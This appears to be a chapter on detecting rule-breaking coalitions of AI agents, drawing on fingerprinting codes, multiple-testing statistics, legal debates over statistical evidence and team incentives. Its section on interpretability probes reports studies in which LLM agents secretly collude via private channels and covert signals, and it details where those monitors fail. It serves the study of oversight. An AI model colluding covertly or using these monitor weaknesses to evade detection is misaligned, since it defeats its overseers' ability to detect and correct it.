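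## Tracing violators who act together

Violators who coordinate can split an excess so that none of them stands out. In the running example, if ten agents each take 1 unit a day too much, instead of one agent taking 10 too much, the total rises by the same amount and the monitor still needs only 11 days to detect the violation. Identifying the violators is much harder, even with a meter on every agent. The meters would clearly reveal a lone violator using 20 units, but with ten violators, a one-day test that flags 5% of innocent agents would catch two or three of them and wrongly flag four or five of the 90 innocent agents.

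With only totals and random daily schedules, a full regression needs about 133 days of data to identify agents that each take 10 extra units. To reach the same accuracy when each agent takes 1 extra unit, it needs about 3,300 days, or nine years. If $c$ members split an excess equally, each member's part is divided by $c$, and the amount of data needed to identify them grows roughly with $c^2$. Splitting the excess makes a coalition harder to identify only if its members keep to their shares, which cartels often struggle to enforce.

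Members can also offset one another. If one agent uses 15 units a day and its partner uses 5, the total still averages 1,000 and no test of the total will detect the violation. This does no harm when the rule exists only to limit the load on the server, and systems of tradable quotas allow it. If each agent's own limit matters, the monitor needs more information, such as a record of which agents were active each day. That record would help if the two agents were sometimes active on different days, because the total would be 5 units too high when only the first was active and 5 too low when only the second was.

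### Marked copies

Cryptographers have developed a method for tracing coalitions that leak films and other digital content, with a proven limit on false accusations. Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* describes a distributor that cuts a film into short segments and makes two almost identical versions of each, version 0 and version 1. Every user gets a different sequence of versions, called a *fingerprint*. If one user leaks a copy, the distributor reads the fingerprint and looks up its owner.

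A coalition can compare its members' copies and blend them into a new one, and the distributor sees only the blend. Tracing is possible under the *marking assumption* that, in any segment where all the members have the same version, the blend has that version too. Where their versions differ, the members can use either. The assumption is reasonable if the members can find the marks only by comparing copies.

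Even so, a blend can be ambiguous:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaked blend | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of these users could have made the blend, so any user the distributor accuses might be innocent. Blayer and Tassa note that a scheme with only two versions of each segment can never be free of error. But if the distributor chooses the fingerprints at random and keeps them secret, two users who don't know the third user's copy are very unlikely to produce a long blend that fits all three pairs equally well.

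### Tardos's construction

In 2003 Gábor Tardos published a code of this kind whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest possible. Let $n$ be the number of users, $c$ the largest coalition the distributor wants to be able to trace, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted probability of accusing any innocent user. The number of segments is

$$m = 100\,c^2 \ln(n/\varepsilon)$$

The scheme has four steps:

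1. For each segment, the distributor picks a secret *bias* $p$ between 0 and 1. It draws an angle at random between almost 0 and almost 90 degrees and squares its sine, so about half of the biases are below 0.15 or above 0.85.
2. It gives each user version 1 of that segment with probability $p$, and version 0 otherwise.
3. When a blend turns up, the distributor scores every user on each segment where the blend has version 1. A user who also has version 1 gains $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ points, and a user who has version 0 loses $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ points.
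4. It accuses every user whose total score exceeds $Z = 20\,c \ln(n/\varepsilon)$.

If the bias is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. Sharing a rare version with the blend is much stronger evidence than sharing a common one.

An innocent user gains 3 points with probability 0.1 and loses a third of a point with probability 0.9, which averages zero. For each scored segment, the average is zero and the standard deviation is 1 point, whatever the bias. The coalition can't change either value, because it knows nothing about the innocent user's copy when it makes the blend.

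The coalition's combined score, however, has to rise. Suppose $x$ of its $c$ members have version 1 of a segment and the blend has version 1. Their scores add up to $(x - cp)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. To find what this pattern of versions contributes on average, multiply that sum by the probability of the pattern and by the density of the biases, and add up over all biases:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \; p^x(1-p)^{c-x} \; \frac{x-cp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \, dp = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[p^x(1-p)^{c-x}\Big]_0^1$$

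If the members' versions differ, $x$ is between 0 and $c$ and the result is zero. The members can choose either version in these segments, but their choice makes no difference to their combined score on average. If all of them have version 1, the marking assumption forces them to use it, and the result is $1/\pi$. If all have version 0, so does the blend, and nobody scores. The coalition therefore gains about 0.32 points per segment whatever it does. (This ignores the small gaps at the ends of the range of angles, which lower the figure slightly.)

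The members share this gain, so they average $m/(\pi c)$ points each, while an innocent user's score varies by up to $\sqrt{m}$. For a member's average to stand out from that variation, $m$ has to grow with $c^2$, just as the monitor of the shared server needs about $c^2$ times as much data when $c$ agents share an excess.

### A thousand users and ten colluders

Suppose a distributor has 1,000 users, wants to trace coalitions of up to ten, and accepts a 0.1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. Then $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ is about 13.8, the code needs about 138,000 segments, and the threshold is about 2,760 points. An innocent user's score has a standard deviation of at most 372 points, so the threshold is at least 7.4 standard deviations above the innocent average. Members of a ten-person coalition average about 4,400 points. Tardos's proof implies that the chance that all ten escape is less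 than one in $10^{15}$.

Doubling the size of the coalition quadruples the length of the code, but having ten times as many users adds only 17%. A code of 138,000 segments is long for a film, since two hours at 24 frames a second is about 173,000 frames. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, reduced the constant from 100 to 23.79 by combining a tighter proof with a score that also counts segments where the blend has version 0. That shortens the code in the example to about 33,000 segments. For very large coalitions, their constant falls to about 4.93. The proofs also require longer codes than seem necessary in practice, since Blayer and Tassa found in simulations that codes at least 16 times shorter than Tardos's worked.

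Blayer and Tassa also object to the balance between the two errors. Accusing an innocent user is much worse than missing a pirate once, yet Tardos's original settings make a miss far less likely than a false accusation. They suggest letting the scheme miss a coalition up to three quarters of the time, which would allow a shorter code. Pirates tend to leak repeatedly, so the distributor would still catch one after four leaks on average. This trade-off is sensible for films, but less so if a single violation could do serious damage.

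The limit on false accusations holds for coalitions of any size, and only the guarantee of catching someone depends on $c$. If 20 users collude against the code designed for 10, they average about 2,200 points each, below the threshold, so all of them may escape. The chance of accusing an innocent user is still at most 0.1%. The fixed pooling designs used in group testing do not guarantee a limit on false accusations when there are more violators than expected.

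### Catching one member or all of them

Tardos's code guarantees only that the distributor will catch at least one member. The proof shows that the coalition's combined score exceeds $c$ times the threshold, so at least one member must be above it, but the others may not be. No scheme that works only from the blend could always do better, because the members might leak one person's copy unchanged, and that copy contains no information about the rest.

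The distributor can do better if it can respond while the leak continues, for example when pirates rebroadcast a television channel live. It can cut off each user whose score passes the threshold and keep marking the segments it sends to everyone else. The remaining colluders then have to use their own copies. Laarhoven (2013), in *Efficient Probabilistic Group Testing Based on Traitor Tracing*, reports that schemes like this catch every colluder with high probability and that the number of segments they need still grows with $c^2$.

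Laarhoven also relates fingerprinting to group testing. The users who have version 1 of a segment form a pool. If the blend had version 1 whenever at least one colluder did, each segment would be an ordinary pooled test. Laarhoven's method for that case needs about $2c \ln n$ tests in a large population, or 138 for ten violators among 1,000. When the coalition can choose the outcome wherever its members' versions differ, *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the best achievable length as about $2c^2 \ln n$, or 1,380 segments, which is about $c$ times as many. The distributor also has to vary the biases, whereas one fixed bias is enough for pooled tests.

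Fingerprinting is better suited to tracing leaks than to monitoring a shared server. A company could give each of its AI agents a slightly different copy of a confidential file and, if a blended copy appeared outside the company, score the agents as Tardos scores users. Fingerprinting would not help with the total use of a shared server, because its limit on false accusations depends on innocent users having no influence on the blend, and every honest agent's use affects the total.

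### Looking inside the agents

Another way to find a coalition of AI agents is to examine the agents themselves. A language model computes numbers, called *activations*, as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations. Using probes this way requires access to every agent's internal state, which a monitor who sees only totals does not have. A company can use probes on models it runs itself, but not on other companies' agents or on models it can reach only through an online service.

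In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested probes on committees of four agents that discussed a decision and voted. In half the runs, two agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained a probe to tell these two from the honest agents, then tried five ways of combining information from all four into one score for the group. One used the highest individual score, and another subtracted the average of the lowest two scores from the average of the highest two.

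They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. They then tried the same probes on six other kinds of task, such as code review and stock recommendations, and on a blackjack game in which one agent secretly signalled to another. The table shows the best of the five methods in each case:

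| Model | Committees | Other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because a language model that was given examples and read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. But the table overstates how well the method would work in practice, since no single way of combining the scores was best everywhere and a monitor would have to choose one in advance. A method with a high AUROC can also miss many colluding groups when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method on Llama caught only 38% of colluding groups in the other tasks. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best AUROC on those tasks was between 0.64 and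 0.74, depending on the number of colluders.

### Told to collude or choosing to

These tests counted every agent instructed to collude as a colluder, and no honest agent had such instructions, so a probe could score well by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also reconstructed AcMAS, a detector proposed in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Their reconstruction flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

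Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the innocent examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a 1% false positive rate. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for part of the drop. But the original probe also flagged 59% of runs where the instructed agents had neither privately agreed to collude nor voted for the target, so it was responding to more than their choices.

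To isolate the decision, the researchers gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to join, and trained a probe to tell joiners from refusers. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instructions, so the activations contain some information about the choice. Used as an alarm, the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate, and more training examples did not help.

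For finding out who is colluding, Mohsin and Rahman used a *scan statistic*, which does not need to know the size of the coalition. For each possible group of suspects $C$, it compares the group's average probe score with everyone else's:

$$S(C) = \frac{\text{average in } C - \text{average outside } C}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/(n-|C|)}}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of suspects and $n$ the number of agents. If five agents score 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the statistic is 2.0 for the first agent alone, 3.1 for the first two and 2.2 for the first three, so the method selects the first two. For any given group size, the highest scorers give the highest statistic, so a computer doesn't have to try every combination. With the probe trained on refusers, this method identified the coalitions almost perfectly, but mostly because that probe detected which agents had received the instructions.

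A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the monitor can't see them, for example if an outsider slipped them into a document an agent reads. It may also detect goals that no instruction mentions. Mohsin and Rahman made some agents collude by training the model itself, and their probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. But at the alarm threshold set on the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups, so a monitor would have to reset the threshold using honest groups from the new setting.

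Both teams also tried to detect collusion between agents that had not been told to collude. In this experiment, two agents check each other's work and sometimes approve it without being able to verify it. Rose and colleagues' best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of their five methods did no better than chance. They acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded deliberately. On recordings from an earlier version of the experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on the agents' words scored 0.89. The classifier did better because those agents had discussed their collusion openly.

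## False accusations and what statistical evidence can justify

When violators are rare, a test with low error rates can still accuse far more innocent agents than guilty ones. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, ten of which are violators, and its test flags 95% of violators and 1% of innocent agents. On average it flags 9.5 violators and 99.9 of the 9,990 innocent agents, so its precision is

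$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99.9} \approx 8.7\%$$

More than nine in ten of the flagged agents are innocent. If a tenth of all agents were violators, 91% of those flagged by the same test would be violators.

| Base rate | Precision after one test | Precision after two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 47% |

The monitor rarely knows the base rate and cannot estimate it well from the number of flags. If all 10,000 agents were innocent, the test would flag 100 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The ten violators raise that average only to 109, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

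Juries can make the same mistake. In a California robbery trial, the prosecution alleged that only one couple in 12 million would match the description of the robbers, and the jury convicted a couple who did. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1968. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives a simplified version. A witness sees a killer with a combination of features that only one man in ten million has, and the defendant has them all. If there are a billion men in the world, about 100 of them fit the description, so without other evidence, the chance that the defendant is the killer is 1%. The jury needs this probability, which is the precision, rather than the false positive rate of one in ten million.

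### Testing the same agents again

A second test can remove most of the false accusations. If the company retests the 109 flagged agents and the second test has the same error rates, about nine violators and one innocent agent fail both tests, so precision rises to 90%. However, the company then misses an average of about one of the ten violators, up from 0.5 with a single test.

This works so well because a violator is 95 times as likely as an innocent agent to fail the test, so each failure multiplies the odds of guilt by 95. The odds are 1 to 999 before any test, 95 to 999 after one failure, and 9,025 to 999 after two.

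This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent, meaning that an innocent agent that fails the first test is no more likely than other innocent agents to fail the second. Suppose the first test flagged innocent agents because their workloads were unusual but legitimate, and the second test also measures workload. If it flags 80% of those agents again, about 80 innocent agents remain beside the nine violators, and precision is only 10%. Agent 7, whose activity coincided with a backup job, would fail a regression on another month of data for the same reason it failed the first. A more useful second test would move agent 7 to a server without the backup job and check whether the excess appears there.

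Routine testing creates a different problem. If the company tests every agent once a month and accuses any agent that fails even once, an innocent agent has an 11% chance of being accused within a year:

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

That is more than 1,100 innocent agents. The company could instead require several failures in the same year:

| Failures required in 12 months | Innocent agents accused, on average |
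|---|---|
| 1 | 1,135 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.05 |

Violators fail nearly every month, so even the strictest of these rules catches almost all of them. The calculation again assumes independent errors. If five innocent agents have a permanent workload that looks like a violation, they will fail month after month, and a third of the accused will be innocent even though the rule appeared almost error-free.

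### Any false accusation, or a small share of them

A monitor who tests thousands of agents can try to limit the *family-wise error rate*, which is the chance of accusing at least one innocent agent, or the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of accused agents that are innocent.

The simplest way to limit the chance of even one false accusation is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable chance by the number of agents. To keep the overall chance to 5% among 10,000 agents, the monitor can allow each innocent agent at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being flagged. This works even if the errors are correlated, but it makes violators much harder to catch. If the test scores are normally distributed, the company's test would catch only about a third of violators.

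Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995, which limits the false share. It uses each agent's *p-value*, the probability that an innocent agent would score at least as high. To keep the false share to 10% on average, the monitor:

1. ranks the agents from the smallest p-value to the largest;
2. gives the agent in place $k$ a limit of $k \times 0.1/10{,}000$;
3. finds the last agent in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and accuses that agent and everyone ranked above it.

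Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.000002, 0.000025 and 0.000028, their limits are 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003, and no agent further down the ranking is within its limit. The second p-value is above its limit, but the third is within its limit, so the monitor accuses all three agents. The Bonferroni correction would accuse only the first.

| Rule | Violators caught out of 10 | Innocent agents accused, on average |
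|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false positive rate | 9.5 | 100 |
| One test, false share limited to 10% | 5 to 6 | 0.6 |
| One test, chance of any false accusation limited to 5% | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| Two independent tests, both failed | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The last rule does better than its false positive rate alone would suggest because it uses twice as much data.

The false share is a sensible limit for a list of agents to investigate, because it predicts how much time investigators will waste. It is less suitable for a list of agents to punish, because it is an average over the whole list, and the agents at the bottom are more likely to be innocent than those at the top. In this example, where the false share is 10%, an agent that only just qualifies has nearly a 40% chance of being innocent. For punishment, it is safer to limit the chance of making any false accusation, as the Tardos code does.

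### The rodeo and the prison yard

Suppose the monitor has done all this correctly and an agent is 90% likely to be a violator. Whether that is enough to punish the agent is partly a moral question, and lawyers and philosophers have argued about it for decades. Much of the argument concerns a case that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, which Nunn (2015), in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, quotes in full:

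1. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and only 499 of them paid.
2. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore 50.1%.
3. In a civil case, the claimant wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not.
4. The organisers should therefore win if they sue A for the price of admission.
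5. The same argument works against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid.

Cohen thought it obviously unjust for A to lose, and concluded that the legal standard in the third step cannot be about ordinary probability. Others have looked for the mistake elsewhere. Nunn reports that the legal scholar David Kaye suggested treating the organisers' failure to produce a witness as evidence. They would have been slightly more likely to find one if A had climbed the fence, so the lack of a witness could bring the probability that A did so below half. Kaye also suggested that courts could discount background statistics to give claimants a reason to look for better evidence. That is a good reason to be cautious about statistical evidence from a company that could have metered its agents and chose not to.

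Kaye's first point works because 50.1% is so close to the threshold, so it helps much less with a case that Charles Nesson published in 1979. A guard dies in a prison yard in an attack by 24 of the 25 prisoners there, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at a probability of 95% or less, so the evidence against each prisoner would meet their standard. Most people who consider the case still think it would be wrong to convict any of the prisoners on this evidence.

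If a monitor saw only that a hundred agents had together used 510 units too much, and knew that each violator took exactly 10 extra, it could conclude that 51 of them had broken the rule. Each agent would then be 51% likely to be guilty, and no further totals would change that.

### Evidence with a causal link to the accused

Thomson argues that cases based only on statistics lack evidence with the right causal connection to the defendant's guilt. In her main example, a weaving taxi forces a driver off the road at night. The driver cannot see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That makes Red Cab 60% likely to be responsible, but the company's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

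Thomson describes several kinds of evidence that would have the right connection. A witness might say the taxi looked red, and would have said so because it was red. Red Cab might have held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, which would explain the accident. Or a red taxi might have crashed four blocks further on with a drunk driver at the wheel, and the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents.

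She argues that a jury relying on statistics without such evidence is right only by luck, even if its verdict is true, and that it is unjust to impose a penalty on that basis. She does not claim that such evidence is more reliable, since a witness may be wrong more often than the statistics. But if an employer's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, she counts the statistics as evidence about a particular applicant's case, because an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire the applicant.

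Her distinction closely matches the difference between detection and attribution. The driver in her example has causally connected evidence that a taxi caused the accident, but not that a red one did. Likewise, a high total on a shared server is causally connected evidence that somebody broke the rule, but not that agent 37 did. A regression on random daily schedules can supply the missing connection. If the total rises by 10 units whenever agent 37 is active, agent 37's own use would explain the increase. A high rate of violations among other agents built by the same team would not connect agent 37 to the violation in this way.

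Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* argues against causal accounts and gives an example that is awkward for Thomson. Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at a rodeo, and hundreds of people copy her. The organisers later pick her at random and sue her, knowing only that 70% of spectators did not pay. Hannah's act caused that figure, yet the evidence against her seems no better than the evidence against anyone else. Thomson could reply that this is the wrong kind of causal connection, since the organisers don't know that Hannah was first. But she would then have to explain what makes a connection the right kind, and her account mostly gives examples instead of a general explanation.

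### Sensitivity and incentives

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases against a bus company. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says that a Blue Bus caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but the Blue Bus Company runs 70% of the buses in the area. The probability is the same in both cases, but courts generally accept the first kind of evidence and not the second.

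They trace the difference to *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, and the court would not have found against it. But Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses, so a court relying on that share would have reached the same verdict. The same distinction applies to lottery tickets. Someone who has seen the winning numbers in the newspaper knows that their ticket lost, but someone who has only calculated the odds does not, even if the chance of error is one in a million in both cases.

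Enoch and colleagues do not think a lack of sensitivity alone is a reason to reject statistical evidence in court. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call preferring the first a fetish about knowledge.

One practical argument against convicting on statistics alone concerns incentives. It is adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. In the example, John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on statistics and 98% of the crowd has not paid, he will face conviction whether he pays or not. If nearly everyone has paid, he will escape conviction even if he climbs the fence. In both cases he has almost no reason to buy a ticket.

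This can be put as a formula. For a penalty $F$, the expected cost of breaking the rule rather than obeying it is

$$F \times (\text{chance of punishment if guilty} - \text{chance of punishment if innocent})$$

The company's test, with rates of 95% and 1%, makes that difference 94 percentage points. Punishing everyone in a group with a high violation rate makes it almost zero. An agent that expects the penalty anyway gains nothing by using only its 10 units.

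Blome-Tillmann's best counterexample is Sarah, who is on her way to the pub when she sees people climbing into a stadium and joins them. If she hadn't joined them, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so a verdict against her is sensitive. But the court has the same evidence as in John's case, namely that she was there and most people there had not paid. The incentive argument has the same problem. A rule that convicted everyone in the stadium would deter Sarah, because she could avoid conviction by going to the pub, yet the case against her seems as weak as the case against John. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend the account against counterexamples.

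Ross points out two further limits to the incentive argument in *Recent work on the proof paradox*. People who know that courts rely on statistics could collect proof of innocence, such as a receipt or a record of where their buses were. And when a DNA match is the only evidence against a suspect, it isn't true that the suspect was certain to be convicted whatever they did. The argument is still a good reason not to punish agents for the average behaviour of their group, but it does not show that statistics can never be enough.

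### Perhaps the intuition is wrong

Some writers accept that conclusion and go further. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Ferdinand Schoeman suggested in 1987, according to Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism*, that the reluctance to convict on statistics may just be an irrational bias. The argument for this view is that it would make verdicts more accurate. Courts regularly convict on the word of eyewitnesses who may be right less than 96% of the time, and acquitting all 25 prisoners would free 24 killers to spare one innocent person.

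Smith objects with another example, in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and the till shows that only one of them paid. Joe is one of the 100, so he is 99% likely to be a thief. If a court convicts Joe on that evidence, it must also convict the other 99, because the evidence against them is identical. It would then knowingly convict an innocent person. If that is unacceptable, and picking out some of the 100 would be arbitrary, the court must acquit them all. Nunn makes a similar argument from American constitutional law, under which some courts have barred prosecutors from using contradictory theories to convict different people of the same crime.

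One objection is that every legal system convicts some innocent people. Smith answers that accepting a risk of mistakes is different from convicting a group that certainly includes an innocent person. The distinction is plausible, but it weakens when many agents are punished. A monitor that punishes 1,000 agents, each with an independent 90% chance of guilt, will almost certainly punish some innocent ones. This case still differs from the riot because each agent's own test result is evidence against it, and most innocent agents pass the test.

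Smith's argument also covers only some cases. As Ross notes, when a single bus causes an accident or a DNA database produces a single match, nothing guarantees that any defendant is innocent. So the argument justifies acquitting the prisoners and the people with televisions, but it leaves open whether a very high probability could be enough in other cases.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) raises a different doubt about these examples. Courts normally start with a particular act and look for whoever did it, rather than starting with a person and asking whether that person did something wrong. This is a fair criticism of the rodeo as a guide to trials, but the rodeo is a better guide to monitoring, since a company that screens 10,000 agents because the total is too high does start with the agents.

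### Paying by market share

Courts have sometimes found a way to compensate victims without deciding who harmed them. From the 1940s to 1971, American drug companies sold diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. Judith Sindell developed a tumour and sued several manufacturers but could not find out which company had made the drug her mother took. About 200 companies had made it, all to the same formula, and pharmacists often dispensed whichever brand they had.

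California already had a rule for a smaller version of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held both responsible unless one could prove that the other had fired that shot. That rule did not fit Sindell's case, because she had sued only a few of the 200 companies and the one responsible might not have been among them.

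The California Supreme Court ruled four to three that her case could go ahead anyway. Justice Stanley Mosk's majority opinion in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) set out a new rule. If a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each maker pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it shows that it could not have made the drug that injured the claimant. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

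Mosk mainly argued that the costs should fall on negligent companies rather than on an innocent victim. The companies objected that they might have to pay for harm done by one another's products, but he replied that each would pay roughly for the harm its own product had done. Suppose 100 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company made 20% of the drug. It pays $200,000 in each case and $20 million in total, which is about the harm it caused, although nobody knows which 20 women took its pills. Under the ordinary standard of proof, a company with 20% of the market would pay nothing, while one with 70% would pay for every injury, including the 30% that its competitors caused.

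Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay a woman it had very probably never harmed. He also complained that the majority had not said how large a share counted as "substantial", and that claimants could choose which companies to sue. His first objection is true of each case separately, but much less troubling if payments match the harm over many cases.

This depends on all the companies having sold the harmful product. Under the same rule, every spectator at the rodeo would owe 50.1% of the admission fee. The organisers would recover the 501 fees they were owed, but almost half the money would come from people who had already paid. A company that divided the cost of an overloaded server among all its agents would impose a group sanction that also penalised the innocent ones.

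Ross notes that market-share liability closely resembles the bus case, in which many people find the same kind of evidence unacceptable. He gives British asbestos cases as another example of courts relaxing the usual requirement. Workers may have breathed in the dust at several workplaces, and an employer can be liable for exposing them to a risk, even without proof that its asbestos caused the disease.

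### Enough to investigate, not enough to punish

The probability a monitor needs depends on what it plans to do. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting against a violator and $C$ the harm of acting against an innocent agent. If these are the only things that matter, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above

$$\frac{C}{B + C}$$

If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violator is worth 20, the threshold for inspecting is about 5%, so a single test with 8.7% precision is enough. If punishing an innocent agent is ten times as bad as letting a violator go, the threshold for punishing is 91%, and even two independent tests fall just short. Thomson similarly explains why criminal and civil cases have different standards of proof: society regards a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal, but sees less difference between the two errors in a civil case.

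The formula alone cannot determine when punishment is justified, because it could justify convicting all 25 prisoners. If Thomson or Smith is right, punishment also requires evidence of a certain kind. Their objections are much weaker against inspections and precautions. Enoch and colleagues note that people often see nothing suspicious in relying on statistics to allocate resources or take precautions against harm. For example, investigators could inspect all 25 prisoners' clothes for blood without declaring any of them guilty.

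Some restrictions are also mild enough to impose on weak evidence. Suppose, as in the running example, that innocent agents use about 10 units a day and violators about 20. The company could cap each of the 109 flagged agents at 12 units a day while it investigates. Each violator's excess would fall from 10 units a day to 2. An ordinary innocent agent would reach the cap on about 2% of days and lose less than 0.01 units a day on average. Suspending all 109 would stop the violations completely, but also stop the work of 100 innocent agents.

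The company could then investigate by metering each flagged agent for a day without announcing it, which would produce the evidence that the first test lacked. A reading above 15 units is at least five standard deviations above what an ordinary honest agent uses, so fewer than one in three million honest agents would exceed it by chance. The company would find nine or ten of the violators with 109 meters instead of 10,000. Each reading would depend on what that agent did, as both Thomson's account and the incentive argument require. But an agent with permission to use 20 units would also exceed 15, so someone has to check what each agent was allowed to do before imposing a penalty.

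## Charging or punishing the whole group

A company that cannot meter its agents, even for a day, can still discourage overuse by charging each agent an amount that depends on the group's total use. The company doesn't have to find the violator, because the violator's charge rises along with everyone else's. It is hard to make the charges large enough to deter each agent, and someone has to bear them when the total is too high.

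### A team that shares everything

Suppose ten people run a business together, and each hour of work adds $60 to output. Work gets more tiring as the day goes on. Working $a$ hours costs a member the equivalent of $3a^2$ dollars, so the tenth hour costs $57 and the eleventh $63. Everyone should therefore work ten hours, which produces $6,000 in total at a cost of $3,000.

If the members split the output equally, a member earns only $6 from working an extra hour. Each member then stops after one hour, and the team produces $600 at a cost of $30, losing 81% of the possible gain.

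Unequal shares would not solve the problem. The economist Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule can get everyone to work efficiently if it always divides exactly what the team produces. For this team, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose some rule makes everyone willing to work ten hours. If one member stops half an hour early, output falls by $30 and that member saves effort worth $29.25.
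2. To deter this, the rule must cut the member's pay by at least $29.25 when output is $5,970.
3. Any of the ten could have caused the same shortfall, and the rule depends only on the total. It must therefore cut all ten members' pay by at least $29.25 each, or $292.50 altogether.
4. But the team has only $30 less to share, so no such rule exists.

Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) gives the general version. When output falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the member responsible saves effort worth almost $\varepsilon$. The total pay of all $n$ members must then fall by almost $n\varepsilon$, which is possible only if $n$ is 1. Border also warns against a shorter proof, in which each member's pay would have to rise by a dollar for every dollar of output, because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. The longer proof also rules out bonuses and sudden penalties.

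The team can deter shirking by agreeing to give up money when output falls short. Suppose each of the ten members gets $600 if output reaches $6,000 and nothing otherwise. A member who shirks then saves effort worth at most $300 and loses $600. But if output came to $5,970, all ten would want to abandon the agreement and share the money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that the team therefore needs an outsider who is entitled to the money and will insist on taking it. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms whose owners and workers are partly separate over partnerships that divide everything among their workers.

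However, as Rasmusen notes, the outsider gains from failure. In the example, the outsider gets nothing if the team succeeds and $5,970 if one member stops half an hour early. The outsider could secretly pay a member $1,000 to stop early, and would still keep $4,970. The scheme is safe only if the outsider has no influence over the work.

The agreement also fails if each member expects the others to stay at home, because nobody can reach $6,000 alone and so nobody has a reason to work. *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups* (Spraggon, 1999) reports that many experiments have found that groups miss the target under contracts like this. The $6,000 example also leaves out chance. If a hundred honest agents in the running example lost their pay whenever the day's total exceeded 1,000 units, they would lose it on half of all days.

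### A tax on everyone's pollution

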